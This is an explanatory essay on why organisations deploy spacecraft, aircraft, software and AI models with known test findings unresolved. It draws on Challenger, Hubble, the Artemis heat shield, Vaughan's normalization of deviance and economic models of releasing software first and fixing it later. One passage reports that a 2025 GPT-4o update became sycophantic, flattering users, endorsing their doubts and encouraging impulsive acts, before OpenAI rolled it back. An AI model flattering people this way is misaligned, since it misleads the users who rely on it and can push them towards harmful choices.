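# Why organisations deploy complex systems with known test findings unresolved

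## What deferring a finding means

In April 1990 NASA launched the Hubble Space Telescope with a misshapen main mirror, so it could not focus properly. A NASA board of inquiry found that two optical tests had shown the error nine years earlier, and that the people who ran them had blamed the test equipment (*The Hubble Space Telescope Optical Systems Failure Report*, 1990).

Organisations often deploy complex systems, including spacecraft, aircraft, software and AI models, after someone has found something wrong with them. The results are sometimes fatal. A finding is a recorded result of a test, evaluation or review that suggests a defect or hazard. Deferring a finding means deploying the system with the finding uncorrected, when people with a say in the release know about it. The term does not imply blame, because some findings are reasonable to defer, but it is hard to tell which ones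 before something goes wrong.

### Three conditions

A case counts as deferral when the finding existed before deployment, someone with a say in the release knew of it, and the organisation deployed the system without correcting the problem. Each flight of a spacecraft is a deployment, so a fault that engineers discover after one mission counts as an existing finding for the next.

These conditions exclude defects that nobody found. Three astronauts died in 1967 when fire broke out in the Apollo 1 capsule during a rehearsal on the launch pad. The NASA engineer Harry Jones recounts in *The Challenger tragedy was caused by an Apollo mistake, terminating risk analysis* that the review board found combustible materials close to possible ignition sources in pure oxygen, a severe hazard that nobody had identified before the fire.

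Deferral also excludes findings that someone raised but no decision-maker heard. Hubble is a borderline case. According to testimony before the NASA board, managers at NASA and at Perkin-Elmer, which made the mirror, did not know that contradictory test data existed, although the data worried some staff in the firm's optics division. Lew Allen, who chaired the board, said that senior personnel at the firm had dismissed the data, as the Los Angeles Times (1990) reported. Hubble is a case of deferral if those people could have held the mirror back, and a failure of communication if they could not.

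Deferred findings need a different remedy from undetected defects and unreported concerns. More testing helps find defects, and a better reporting line helps concerns reach managers, but neither does much when a manager has seen the test result and decides to go ahead.

### What an organisation can do with a finding

A disposition is what the organisation decides about a finding. Five cover most cases:

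- Fix it. After the Apollo 1 fire, NASA made later spacecraft from less combustible materials.
- Restrict use. NASA brought the Artemis II crew back from the Moon on a changed re-entry path, because the same type of heat shield had shed material on the flight before.
- Accept it. Before the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, NASA classed damage to the rubber seals in the booster rockets as an acceptable risk and kept flying.
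- Postpone the fix. Lockheed Martin set about changing how it makes the heat shield for later capsules, while the Artemis II shield stayed as it was.
- Reject the finding as mistaken. Perkin-Elmer's optics staff decided that the test devices were wrong and Hubble's mirror was right.

Only the first is clearly not a deferral. Restricting use leaves the defect in place and makes safety depend on the restriction working, even though it can look like a fix.

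The Artemis heat shield shows how much reasoning a restriction can need. After the uncrewed Artemis I flight of 2022, engineers found more than 100 places where the shield had worn away unexpectedly, and the NASA Office of Inspector General (2024) listed this among the anomalies that posed significant risks to the crew. Aerospace America reported that investigators found the shield's outer layer had not become hot enough to turn porous and let gas escape, so the pressure of the trapped gas blew pieces off. NASA left the Artemis II shield unchanged because the capsule was already assembled.

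NASA shortened the distance the Artemis II capsule could fly between entering the atmosphere and splashing down, which limited the heat shield's time in the troublesome temperature range. The agency announced that its investigation had shown the existing shield could keep the crew safe on this path. Engineers later counted nine spots of lost char on the Artemis II shield, compared with 103 on the Artemis I shield, according to NASA.

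Former astronauts disagreed about the decision before the result was known. Scientific American reported that Charles Camarda objected to using the same shield without first testing the new path on an uncrewed mission, while Danny Olivas, who had taken part in NASA's review, thought the agency had done enough work. The count of nine supports the NASA engineers' account of the physics, since they had predicted less damage by a particular mechanism and then observed it. It does not resolve Camarda's objection to first testing the new path with four people on board.

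NASA's argument for flying the shield is an acceptance rationale, the written case that a known defect is safe enough to proceed with. NASA calls this a flight rationale. The agency's risk-management rules, *NPR 8000.4C*, require a manager who accepts a risk to record the reasons, the assumptions behind them and the interval after which someone will recheck those assumptions. For decisions that affect safety or mission success, the manager signs the case and a technical authority, a specialist with a separate line of responsibility, gives a written opinion on it. If the specialist disagrees, the decision moves up one level; otherwise, the manager must still report it one level up so that someone can keep track of the total accepted risk.

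The same rules sort risks a little differently from the list above. A manager may accept a risk, mitigate it, close it, watch it, research it or elevate it to a superior. Watching a risk means leaving it open with a date or event that will force another look, and researching it means gathering more information before deciding, so neither resolves it. If a finding is still under research on launch day, flying is a deferral even if nobody calls it that. NASA requires managers to justify such implicit acceptances in the same way as explicit ones.

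A waiver is formal permission to proceed with a system that does not meet a requirement. NASA calls it a deviation if it is granted before the requirement is under formal change control. NASA's *Requesting Relief from Agency Mission Assurance Requirements* (2021) describes asking for such relief as "both an expected and accepted part of establishing proper requirements". The request has to explain why compliance is impossible or undesirable, how the risk to the public and the crew would change, what else the project will do to manage that risk, and whether and when it will eventually comply. If human safety is at stake, the people who will bear the risk, or their official representatives, must formally agree to it.

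A waiver and a deferred finding often go together, but they are different. A system can meet every written requirement and still have a worrying test result, because nobody thought to write the requirement that would have caught it. A waiver also doesn't mean that someone skipped the procedure. Jones reports that the presidential commission on Challenger understood NASA's waivers as decisions simply to ignore a launch constraint. The sociologist Diane Vaughan later found that they rested on formal risk assessments. She called what had happened the normalization of deviance, the gradual process by which people come to accept departures from a standard.

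### Where the decision falls

In spaceflight, the last of these decisions usually comes at the flight readiness review, which examines tests, analyses and audits to determine whether a vehicle can fly. The criteria recommended for this review in NASA's *NPR 7123.1D* allow open items and waivers to remain if the reviewers have examined them and judge the remaining risk acceptable. The criteria for the operational readiness review, which determines whether a system can enter operational status, are stricter and call for closing all waivers and anomalies. Projects may adapt both sets of criteria.

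Aircraft certification spreads the decision over years. The manufacturer must show a regulator that the design meets the airworthiness standards. If part of the design does not, the manufacturer can change it, ask the regulator to accept a different feature as equally safe, or seek an exemption. The United States military similarly requires the appropriate authority to accept the risk of a known hazard before people are exposed to it. AcqNotes' *Element 7 “Accept risk and document”* reproduces this rule from the defence department's safety standard.

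Software teams defer findings faster and less formally. In bug triage before a release, they review the open defect reports, judge how serious each defect is and how many users would encounter it, and mark a few as launch-blocking, which means the release waits until someone resolves them. They move the rest to a later version or to a list that they never review again.

An AI developer's launch review borrows from the software model. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, May 2025) describes OpenAI's review. The company ran automated tests of ability and behaviour, had experienced staff try the model by hand, ran safety evaluations, and compared the reactions of a small number of users given the model. The safety evaluations could block a launch, but they dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. The company used tests for hallucination and deception more to track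 progress than to block a launch.

Before OpenAI released an update that April to GPT-4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI launched it anyway because the measurements looked good and trial users liked it. The update turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered people, endorsed their doubts and encouraged impulsive acts. OpenAI called the launch the wrong decision and committed to treating behaviour problems as reasons to block a launch. The case only just meets the first condition for deferral, since the testers had not named sycophancy and no launch test measured it.

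At every one of these meetings, the burden of proof falls either on those who want to proceed, who must show that the system is safe, or on those who want to stop, who must show that it is unsafe. An ambiguous test result holds the system back in the first case and lets it go ahead in the second. Before Challenger's last flight, the burden lay on the engineers, who could not prove to their managers that launching in the cold was dangerous. Jones notes that cancelling a launch formally required quantitative data and that an engineer's concern was not enough. OpenAI's managers similarly had to decide whether to withhold an update on the basis of subjective impressions alone.

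NASA's current written rules, like those for aircraft certification, put the burden of proof on those who want to proceed. But when a project is late and over budget, people in a meeting can shift that burden without changing the written procedure.

### Feedback delay and reversibility

Feedback delay is the time from deployment until the organisation recognises that a defect is causing harm. Reversibility is how far anyone can undo the system, people's exposure to it and the harm it has done.

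The delay in fixing the GPT-4o update was short. OpenAI finished releasing it on a Friday, knew by Sunday that something was wrong, and on Monday began returning users to an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. This ended users' exposure to the update, but even a fix this quick could not undo whatever they had done over the weekend on the model's encouragement.

Hubble's flaw was publicly announced 58 days after launch, and NASA then hoped to correct it in the summer of 1993, more than three years after launch. The harm was lost observing time, and a repair could stop further loss. Challenger broke up 73 seconds after lift-off, and the short delay didn't help because nobody could act on what they learned in time to save the crew.

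The length of the delay also depends on the starting date. Nearly five years passed between the shuttle's first flight in 1981 and the first time the seals caused harm that NASA recognised as such. Engineers had seen damaged seals on earlier flights, but the shuttle had returned safely each time.

An organisation that defers the wrong finding can discover and correct the mistake fairly easily if feedback is quick and most of the effects are reversible. If either condition is missing, it matters much more that the reasons for deferring the finding were right the first time.

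### Why systems ship with open findings

Almost every complex system goes into use with some test findings unresolved. Thorough testing of a large system produces many findings, which vary widely in importance, and some are wrong. Each correction takes time and money. It also changes a system that engineers have already tested, so it can introduce a new defect and must be tested too. An organisation that insisted on resolving every finding might never launch, and its testers would have a reason to record fewer findings.

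NASA's rules do not require a formal process for every minor risk, but they do require managers to track the cumulative effect of the risks they have accepted. This is easy to neglect, because each acceptance can be sensible on its own even when the combined risk to the vehicle is more than anyone would have approved.

The useful question is which findings stay open and why. The reasons can be poor even when the paperwork is complete. Jones describes a shuttle risk study which found that solid-fuel boosters had historically failed in about 1 launch in 40. NASA set that record aside and, citing engineering judgment, assumed a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or even 1 in 10,000.

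Alarming estimates can also mislead. An analysis during the Apollo programme put the chance of success below 5 percent, yet no Apollo astronaut died in space. Jones attributes the extreme care that followed to this early alarm. It is therefore hard to tell whether the forecast was wrong or people heeded it, and outcomes alone are a bad guide to whether a disposition was sound.

The evidence on these decisions comes in several kinds. Organisational theory can explain how conscientious insiders come to accept a defect, though much of it is based on a few famous disasters. Economic models calculate when early release is worthwhile, given assumptions about the costs of delay and failure. Accident investigations reconstruct a single decision in detail, but the investigators know how it ended. The Hubble board conceded that its judgments benefited from hindsight, and Jones finds hindsight bias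 in both shuttle inquiries. Experiments can change one circumstance at a time and measure the effect on people's choices, but the participants usually have little at stake. Estimating how often deferral ends harmlessly requires records and surveys that cover many projects, including the uneventful ones. AI developers' accounts of their own launches are recent and first-hand, but the developers' own judgment is in question.

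## Organisational explanations of why insiders accept a known defect

Explanations of why insiders accept a known defect differ mainly over what they believed when they approved the system. Managers may think the system is dangerous and go ahead anyway. They may have come to believe, after several rounds of analysis, that it is safe. They may each know part of the evidence of danger without anyone having put it together, or they may be unable to tell the serious finding from hundreds of harmless ones. Each explanation should leave different records in an organisation's files.

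Much of the argument is about Challenger, because few organisations have had to disclose so many documents. In *Theorizing disaster*, Vaughan (2004) describes working from more than 122,000 pages of NASA documents and about 9,000 pages of transcripts from 160 interviews by government investigators. Nearly 60 percent of the people interviewed never testified before the presidential commission.

### Amoral calculation

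The simplest explanation is that managers know they are endangering people and decide that the schedule or the money is worth it. Vaughan calls this amoral calculation. The press tended to understand the 1986 report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident (the Rogers Commission) this way. The Los Angeles Times (1986) reported that the panel blamed NASA and contractor managers for letting safety problems go uncorrected while "unrelenting pressure" for more flights was building.

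The Commission came closest to alleging such a calculation in its finding about Morton Thiokol, the company that made the shuttle's boosters. Thiokol first advised against launching in the cold. The Commission concluded that its managers reversed that advice at the urging of NASA's Marshall Space Flight Center, and against the views of their own engineers, "in order to accommodate a major customer". *NASA Challenger Launch Decision*, a review by the aviation consultancy Aerossurance, mentions a related suspicion that Thiokol was worried about its bid for a new booster contract. Nobody proved the rumours that the White House or NASA headquarters had pressed for the launch.

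If managers were calculating in this way, one would expect their private estimates of the danger to be worse than the official ones. There might be notes weighing the cost of delay against the chance of an accident, and signs that someone had removed bad news before it reached senior managers. Engineers and managers would have disagreed for years, since only the managers stood to gain.

Even a selfish manager has good reason to avoid a public disaster, so amoral calculation explains the decision to fly only if the manager also believes that failure is unlikely this time or that someone else will bear the consequences. If the manager sincerely believes that failure is unlikely, the explanation is hard to separate from honest misjudgment. *Power to Explore*, a history of the Marshall centre, summarises the Commission as holding that managers "had known (or should have known)" that the booster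 joints were hazardous. They may have been calculating if they knew, but every other explanation remains open if they only should have known.

Vaughan had previously studied corporate crime, and she began with the hypothesis that NASA managers had committed misconduct. She reasoned that misconduct requires broken rules, so she checked the three most controversial violations alleged by the Commission against NASA's written procedures. In the thirteenth month of her research she found that the managers had complied with the rules, and she abandoned the hypothesis.

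That test is weaker than it sounds, because a manager can follow every rule and still know that a flight is dangerous. Her evidence about delays is better. NASA postponed launches so often that the press criticised the delays. Challenger's last launch was postponed three times, and the Columbia launch before it seven times. The booster engineers who opposed the Challenger launch had earlier caused a two-month delay, which would be unlikely if managers put the schedule above everything else.

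### Normalization of deviance

In place of misconduct, Vaughan proposed that engineers and managers had together talked themselves into accepting the damage, using NASA's own safety procedures. In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996) she found the same five steps repeated from flight to flight:

1. Engineers see a signal of danger, such as damage that the design did not predict.
2. They officially acknowledge it as a risk.
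3. They review the evidence, with tests and calculations of how much damage the part can survive.
4. They officially accept the risk and record why.
5. The shuttle launches.

At the first review, engineers compare the damage to the shuttle with what the design allows. If the shuttle comes back, they use that flight as evidence at the next review. There they compare the new damage with the damage they accepted last time, and the difference looks small. After several reviews, they may accept damage they would have rejected at the start, although nobody proposed so large a change.

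Testimony about the boosters' rubber seals shows that the amount of damage considered acceptable rose. According to the Rogers Commission, neither NASA nor Thiokol had expected hot gas to touch the seals. When gas burned them, engineers worked out how much rubber a seal could lose and still hold. Lawrence Mulloy, who ran the booster project at Marshall, agreed with a member of the Commission that the criteria for flight had risen as experience of damage grew. He defended the margin as wide. The deepest erosion found in a joint between booster segments was 0.053 inches, and a seal had survived 0.125 inches in tests, about two and a half times as much.

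The Commission's Alton Keel pointed out that earlier flight reviews had relied on a much thinner margin of about 5 percent, with predicted erosion of up to 0.090 inches against a limit of 0.095. Both calculations measured how close a damaged seal was to failing, although the original design had allowed no damage.

Vaughan also explains why years of damage did not alarm people. Some signals were mixed, because a flight with damage led to a repair and then to several flights without damage. Others were weak, because the damage seemed to come from circumstances unlikely to recur. Eventually the damage became routine, and people took its regularity as a sign that engineers understood it.

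It can be hard to tell this process from ordinary learning. Vaughan told the journalist Davies (1996) that no test could simulate all the forces on a shuttle, so engineers had to learn by flying it. Flight experience does sometimes show that a limit was too strict. A revision is sound when engineers understand why the damage happens and check the new limit against the original requirement as well as the last exception. Decisions about the seals fell well short of this standard. As late as August 1985, Thiokol was planning a "referee test" because it and NASA still disagreed about how far the joint opened under pressure.

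If normalisation is the right explanation, the files should contain sincere technical arguments signed by both engineers and managers, and the limits in those arguments should loosen over time. Private and official estimates of the danger should also roughly match. Vaughan found that they did in the flight risk assessments. The engineers who opposed the last launch had drawn up the earlier charts that supported flying.

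### Production pressure and structural secrecy

Vaughan thought that production pressure, the pressure to proceed because of schedule, cost or competition, was one of two conditions that kept the cycle going. Congress and the White House had cut the shuttle's budget at the outset, and NASA needed frequent launches to justify its funding. Vaughan tre ​ats this pressure as part of a wider "culture of production", in which engineers learn in training and at work that competent people compromise between cost, schedule and safety, so no one has to order them to take a risk.

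A booster manager told Vaughan that he spent far more time on the parachutes than on the seals. If the parachutes failed, the boosters sank and NASA lost expensive hardware, whereas eroded seals had no serious economic consequences. He was clearly setting his priorities by money, but he doesn't seem to have weighed it against anyone's life. Production pressure had also shifted the burden of proof to the people who wanted to stop. The project's chief engineer told Vaughan that a redesign needed a strong justification because it took money and time, and that somebody would have had to show that the joint was unsafe to fly.

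Amoral calculation and normalization both involve this pressure, so evidence of pressure alone can't show which explanation is right. They differ in whether people recognised that they were trading away safety.

The other condition was structural secrecy, in which hierarchy and the division of labour prevent the people who could stop a problem from learning how serious it is, even though no one is hiding it. NASA's flight readiness review had four levels. At the lowest, engineers argued for a day over thick packages of charts. By the top level, Vaughan found, the booster team had two pages and ten minutes, and the ambiguous data was no longer included. In *System Effects*, a later comparison of the two shuttle accidents, Vaughan adds that NASA's internal safety staff depended on the agency for money and couldn't run their own tests. An outside safety panel was independent but inspected infrequently.

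Arnold Aldrich, who managed the shuttle programme, told the Commission that the booster project did not class seal erosion as an anomaly, so nobody logged it as one and no anomaly reports passed from flight to flight. Treating the damage as normal had also removed it from the anomaly-reporting system, which was meant to draw attention to it.

Structural secrecy should be distinguishable from deliberate concealment. Routine summarising would remove detail on every subject as reports moved up the hierarchy, while a manager with something to hide would remove the damaging parts. The evidence on the seals is mixed. In August 1985 Thiokol and Marshall managers gave NASA headquarters a detailed briefing that listed every earlier instance of erosion and concluded that it was safe to fly, which is hard to reconcile with concealment. But the Commission also found that three senior officials, including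 Aldrich, did not know about the formal launch constraint on the seals or the six consecutive waivers of it.

People have since used the term more loosely. AHRQ PSNet's *The Challenger Launch Decision* (2005), a summary on an American patient-safety site, describes "a tendency toward secrecy within silos". That phrase suggests that people withheld information, which is close to the explanation Vaughan meant to replace.

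### Incubation and drift

The British sociologist Barry Turner had already argued in *Man-Made Disasters* (1978) that disasters develop over years. He studied public inquiry reports and described an incubation period, in which events that contradict accepted beliefs about a hazard build up without anyone noticing or understanding them. The information is often spread across several organisations. Experts dismiss complaints from outsiders, and a familiar problem can act as a decoy that draws attention from a worse one. NASA's booster parachutes are a good example of such a decoy.

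Turner and Vaughan differ over whether anyone considers all the warnings together. In Turner's typical case nobody does until after the disaster, so the files should contain scattered warnings but no record of a meeting that reviewed them all. Many such cases are failures of communication and would not count as deferral. In Vaughan's account of NASA, people met repeatedly to discuss the recurring damage and decided each time that it was acceptable. Better communication might have prevented the disasters Turner describes, but it would have helped less at NASA, where, Vaughan says, everyone knew about the damage.

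Jens Rasmussen, a Danish safety researcher, gave a more general explanation in *Risk Management in a Dynamic Society* (1997). He described people at work as operating within three limits, beyond which the organisation goes bankrupt, the work becomes too much to bear, or the work becomes unsafe. Managers push people away from bankruptcy, and people look for easier ways to do the job. Both pressures move them towards the limit of safe operation. They can't see exactly where that limit lies, and in a system with several layers of protection, weakening one layer usually has no visible effect.

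Sidney Dekker developed the idea in *Drift into Failure* (2011). He stressed that the steps are small, that each starts from the previous one, and that regulators may help by approving them. One of his examples is the Alaska Airlines crash of 2000, which killed 88 people after a screw mechanism in the aircraft's tail wore out. The airline had lengthened the time between greasings step by step, and its regulator had accepted the changes.

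Drift doesn't require a test finding, since a maintenance interval can grow for years without any test showing a defect that someone has to accept. Drift therefore explains deferral less well than Vaughan's account does, but it is easier to check. A researcher can plot maintenance intervals, staffing and safety margins over time. If there was drift, they should move mostly in one direction, and if they show no trend, there was none.

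### Defects that look like all the others

Charles Perrow doubted that better management could prevent every disaster. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), written after the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, he argued that some systems are both interactively complex, meaning that their parts can affect one another in ways nobody foresaw, and tightly coupled, meaning that one failure leads to the next too quickly for people to intervene. In such a system, several faults that each look trivial beforehand can combine into a catastrophe.

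In a 2011 paper, *737-Cabriolet*, the sociologist John Downer added the concept of an epistemic accident, which happens because engineers held a wrong belief that they had good reason to hold at the time. His main case is the 1988 Aloha Airlines flight on which part of the cabin roof tore away. Many tiny fatigue cracks had joined up in a way the designers had not expected, given their understanding of metal fatigue. Downer argued that tests can't rule out such accidents because engineers must rely on theory to decide what to test and how to interpret the results.

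On either view, investigators who know the outcome will find a warning that someone should have heeded, because a large project has so many warnings on file. Independent experts could test this by trying to pick out the fatal defect from the file as it stood before the accident. If they do no better than chance, much of the warning's apparent importance comes from hindsight. An epistemic accident should also force engineers to revise a widely supported theory.

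Alarming documents were common in the shuttle programme. Vaughan notes that NASA ranked each of the shuttle's 60,000 component parts by the consequences of failure and placed more than 700 in the same category as the boosters. When the Thiokol engineer Roger Boisjoly warned of "catastrophe" in a 1985 memo, he was using the official term for that category. Vaughan argues that his managers therefore did not read the memo as the cry of alarm it later seemed to be.

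Even so, by the end the seals stood out. They had a launch constraint and a task force, and on the eve of the launch Thiokol advised against flying, which Aerossurance says the company had never done before. Seal damage was also more common on colder flights. The Commission counted damage on all four flights with joint temperatures of 63°F or below, but on only three of the twenty at 66°F or above. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven with damage was about 1 in 300. This figure somewhat overstates the strength of the warning, because the Commission already knew to look at temperature. The night before the launch, managers had compared only the flights with damage, which hid the pattern, and it is unclear whether anyone had all the data in one place.

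Perrow did not regard Challenger as a normal accident, because a single component failed in a way that engineers had feared. In an afterword to the 1999 edition of his book, he argued that managers had used their power to override engineers and that Vaughan had substituted culture for power in her explanation.

### Vaughan and the Rogers Commission

The Commission and Vaughan agree on more than their reputations suggest. Ten years before Vaughan's book described the same pattern, the Commission wrote that NASA and Thiokol responded to damage by increasing the amount they considered "acceptable". The Commission blamed managers for minimising the problem and keeping it from their superiors, whereas Vaughan attributed the pattern to a mistaken belief that managers and engineers shared.

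Vaughan argues that the Commission's methods produced its picture of bad managers and good engineers. The Commission had three months, and of the fifteen working engineers who took part in the teleconference on the eve of the launch, it called only the seven who opposed launching. The physicist Richard Feynman, a member, was astonished to see the words "acceptable risk" on the booster charts and compared NASA's decisions to Russian roulette. Vaughan found the same words on charts for other shuttle parts. She also found a NASA document from before the first flight that described them as the standard label for any risk left after engineers had done what they could.

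Some of her corrections are less well supported. She says the Commission misreported a 1977 memo by the Marshall engineer Leon Ray. In that memo, Ray called "no change" to the booster joint unacceptable but did not reject the design outright. The Commission's chapter on the history of the joint gives his wording correctly. It also quotes a 1979 memo, written by Ray and signed by a superior, that called Thiokol's position on the adequacy of the joint "completely unacceptable", so early dissent was stronger than the 1977 memo suggests.

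Vaughan's claim that nobody broke the rules is also open to dispute. Aldrich testified that critical problems were supposed to reach him and, through him, headquarters. He thought the summer 1985 reviews of the seals, which bypassed his office, went against the documented reporting channels. She describes a launch constraint as a way to ensure extra review, but two Thiokol engineers who worked on the seals told the Commission they hadn't realised there was one.

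Other records are consistent with either explanation. In December 1985 Brian Russell of Thiokol formally asked for the seal problem to be closed, although the company was still looking for a fix. When the Commission asked why, he replied, "Because I was asked to do it." This could be the obedience to procedure that Vaughan describes, or a way to get an awkward item off the agenda before the next flight.

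Vaughan sent her draft to the people she had interviewed and reports that only Boisjoly disputed her interpretation. He told her, "You make us sound like puppets," and felt that she had stripped him of his capacity to act. Two of his colleagues at Thiokol also had doubts before the launch, which counts against the idea that everyone shared the same belief. Robert Ebeling testified that he wanted the company to stop shipping motors until it fixed the seals, though he conceded that he had not told "the right people". Allan McDonald, the company's senior representative at the launch site, argued for delay even after his managers had reversed their advice. According to Aerossurance, his memoir describes untruthful behaviour by some NASA and Thiokol staff after the accident, but this is weak evidence of what they believed before it.

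Everyone in this dispute has a stake in the outcome. Managers whom the Commission had blamed had reason to welcome a theory of honest error, and Boisjoly had reason to resist one. The 1986 testimony is more helpful, and it partly supports Vaughan. Boisjoly told the Commission that test results had given him a "comfort basis" for continuing to fly as long as conditions stayed within past experience. He objected when the forecast cold fell outside it.

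Vaughan's explanation is therefore strongest for the years in which engineers and managers approved flights together. It is weaker for the night before the launch, when the engineers who knew the seals best no longer believed the risk was acceptable. After they objected, four Thiokol managers made the final decision without them. Vaughan attributes even this to everyone's habit of deferring to hierarchy and expecting quantitative proof. Perrow's point about power seems to explain the decision better, because years of accepted damage can explain why the engineers had to prove the danger, but the managers still chose to overrule them.

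### Can the theory be refuted?

Vaughan's account can seem to fit any accident. After a damaged flight, it can explain why people felt reassured whether the next flight was clean (a mixed signal) or also damaged (a routine signal). An analyst who knows that a disaster followed can nearly always find one of these patterns. The explanation also risks being circular if the analyst infers a culture from the decisions and then uses that culture to explain them.

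The loss of the shuttle Columbia in 2003 supports Vaughan's explanation of the Challenger accident less than it first appeared to. Foam had struck the spacecraft on earlier flights, and NASA had come to accept the strikes. The accident board found nearly the same organisational causes as Vaughan had found for Challenger, but it did not reach them independently. Vaughan recounts in *NASA Revisited* that she testified to the board, joined its staff and wrote a chapter of its report. She had also warned in 1996 that NASA's budget pressures were returning, and she later described this as predicting another accident. The warning gave no date or mechanism, and the shuttle was dangerous enough that other theories would also have given reason to expect a second loss.

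The theory's explanation of a single case can be tested and found wrong. A memo in which the approving managers privately called the flight unsafe would count heavily against it, as would evidence that reviewers kept returning to the original requirement and never loosened the limit. Vaughan's first hypothesis could be checked in a similar way, and she gave it up.

A broader test of Vaughan's explanation could include the findings that did stop flights. Vaughan notes that NASA always halted the shuttle to fix clear threats, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine. Under the same pressure, then, NASA stopped flights for some findings and deferred others. Researchers could take every anomaly from the programme and have people who did not know the outcomes classify each signal as strong, mixed, weak or routine. If NASA deferred strong signals as readily as the rest, that would count against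 her explanation.

To show that normalization causes disasters, researchers also need to study organisations that avoided them. Vaughan (2024) lists her 2021 book on air traffic control, *Dead Reckoning*, as her "negative case", a system that mostly gets things right. The comparison is useful, but air traffic control differs from spaceflight in many ways, including how often controllers practise. Vaughan has also extended the concept to failing relationships and to social work institutions that come to treat evidence of abuse by foster families as normal, and has suggested that the gradual acceptance of anomalies is part of all change. If so, it also happens in organisations that never have a disaster, and finding it after an accident does little to explain why the accident happened.

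## Economic models of releasing first and fixing later

An organisation can defer a finding without making any of the mistakes Vaughan and Turner described. A firm that judges a defect accurately should release the product and repair it afterwards if waiting would cost more than the defect is likely to. Economists and software engineers have worked out when this holds, mostly for commercial software, because a software firm can send the same repair to every customer.

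### When to stop testing

Okumoto and Goel published a classic model of the release decision in 1980. They assumed that testers find defects at a rate proportional to the number left, so each day of testing finds fewer than the day before, while the daily cost of testing stays the same. The cheapest time to release is when another day of testing would save exactly what it costs:

*a × b × e^(−bt) × (c₂ − c₁) = c₃*

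Here *a* is the number of defects at the start, *b* is the rate at which testers find the remaining defects, and *t* is the number of days of testing. Correcting a defect costs *c₁* before release and a larger sum, *c₂*, afterwards. A day of testing costs *c₃*.

Suppose a program has 100 defects and testers find about 5 percent of the remaining defects each day. Fixing a defect costs $1,000 before release and $10,000 after it, and testing costs $5,000 a day. On the first day, testers find about five defects, which saves about $45,000 in repair costs. By day 44 they find roughly half a defect a day, which saves about $5,000 and only covers the cost of testing, so the firm should stop and release the program with about 11 defects still in it.

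In the model, the number of defects left at release does not depend on how many there were at the start. August and Niculescu (2013), in *The Influence of Software Process Maturity and Customer Error Reporting*, cite figures of 7.5 defects per thousand lines of code for organisations with the least disciplined development processes and 1.05 for those with the most. In the example, a program with seven times as many defects would need about 39 more days of testing, but the firm would still release it with 11 left. Sloppy work is therefore a reason to test for longer, not to release with more defects.

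Later researchers added costs that Okumoto and Goel had left out. A firm that releases too early pays for repairs and loses customers' goodwill, and one that releases too late pays penalties and loses revenue, according to *Optimal Release Time Decision from Fuzzy Mathematical Programming Perspective* (2015).

The testers never found the 11 defects in the example, so these are not deferred findings. The model also assumes that all defects are equally costly, whereas people at a release meeting have to decide about a particular one. August and Niculescu's model is closer to deferral because it includes defects that the firm has detected but not yet fixed.

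Users also test the program after its release. The more people use it and report errors, the faster the firm finds what is wrong. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, was receiving 2.5 million crash reports a day in 2010. In-house testers often can't reproduce the errors customers encounter, because the cause lies in the customer's own combination of hardware and software. A firm can therefore get some information only by releasing its product.

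Each defect can annoy more people as a product gains users, so in August and Niculescu's model the firm loses goodwill in proportion to the number of defects multiplied by the number of users. A defect found in the first weeks therefore loses the firm less goodwill than one that remains until the product is popular. August and Niculescu found that a firm should sometimes release later when its customers report more errors, even though such customers are better testers. Each report costs money to process, and if that cost is high compared with the lost goodwill, finding the defects in-house can be cheaper.

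### Why patches favour early release

Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2006), in *Sell First, Fix Later*, asked how a software firm should divide its effort between improving a product before release and repairing it afterwards. Their answer depends on the cost of a patch, a small update that corrects a defect in software already in use. Developing a patch costs about the same whether ten people or ten million install it, and distributing each additional copy costs almost nothing.

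In an invented example, whether a firm should fix a defect before or after release depends on how many customers it has. Fixing the defect after release costs $500,000 more, because engineers must build a patch and test it on versions already in use. Each customer gains $5 from having the product a month sooner, after allowing for the trouble the defect causes. With 10,000 customers, early release is worth $50,000, less than the extra cost. With a million customers, it is worth $5 million, and the firm should release now and patch later.

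A manufacturer of physical goods can't spread the cost this way. If each recalled car needs a new part, selling ten times as many cars makes the recall about ten times as expensive. In Arora and colleagues' model, market size doesn't affect the quality of physical goods, but a larger market gives a software firm a reason to release earlier with more bugs.

The $5 in the example has to be each customer's gain after subtracting the harm from the defect. If that harm were greater than the value of a month's early use, a larger market would increase the total loss, and the fact that the firm could patch the defect cheaply would not justify exposing more people in the meantime.

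Arora and colleagues found that a monopolist releases software later, and with fewer bugs, than is socially optimal, meaning best for the firm and its customers taken together. Its customers would have preferred a buggier product sooner. A monopolist raises its price by selling to fewer people than would benefit from the product, and with a smaller market it gains less from releasing early and from making a fixed investment in patching.

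In a working paper of the same title, Arora, Caulkins and Telang (2003) added a competitor to the model. The firm whose product customers value more always enters the market earlier than a monopolist would. Its first version has more bugs, but customers can use the product sooner and get better support later because the firm spends more on patching. Early entry and patching reinforce each other, since a firm that can fix bugs quickly has less reason to delay release.

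Production pressure looks less harmful in the working paper's model than in Vaughan's account of NASA. In the model, competition brings release closer to the date customers would prefer, provided the firm makes repairs afterwards. An outsider can therefore learn little from a buggy first version about whether the firm was careless, but may learn more from the firm's record of repairing earlier versions.

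Whether firms fix flaws after release also depends on their competitors. *Competition and patching of security vulnerabilities* examined flaws shared by several vendors and used the time each took to issue a patch as a measure of quality. It found that patching times depended on competition from rivals with the same flaw, and also on vendors in other markets that shared it. Vendors also leave some known bugs unpatched. Vasek and Castellucci, in *Strategically Holding Back Bugs and Patches*, note that most academic work assumes vendors must patch every bug, and they describe situations in which not patching a known bug serves the vendor's interests.

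### Who bears the harm and who installs the patch

The conclusion that a monopolist waits too long to release holds only if customers' losses reduce the firm's profits. This can happen when customers expect bugs and refuse to pay full price, or when they suffer from bugs and stop buying. It doesn't happen when buyers can't judge the product, can't leave, or aren't the people the defect hurts. The firm then keeps the gains from early release while others bear part of the harm, so even a monopolist may release too early.

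The models also understate the difficulty of repair if users do not install patches. Microsoft issued a patch on 14 March 2017 for the Windows flaw that the WannaCry ransomware exploited two months later. So many machines were still unpatched that WannaCry spread quickly, and a month after that another attack, NotPetya, spread through the same flaw. A year after WannaCry, some reputable companies had still not finished patching. The flaw came to light long after release, so it was not a deferred finding, but the case shows that harm can continue for months after a vendor issues a patch.

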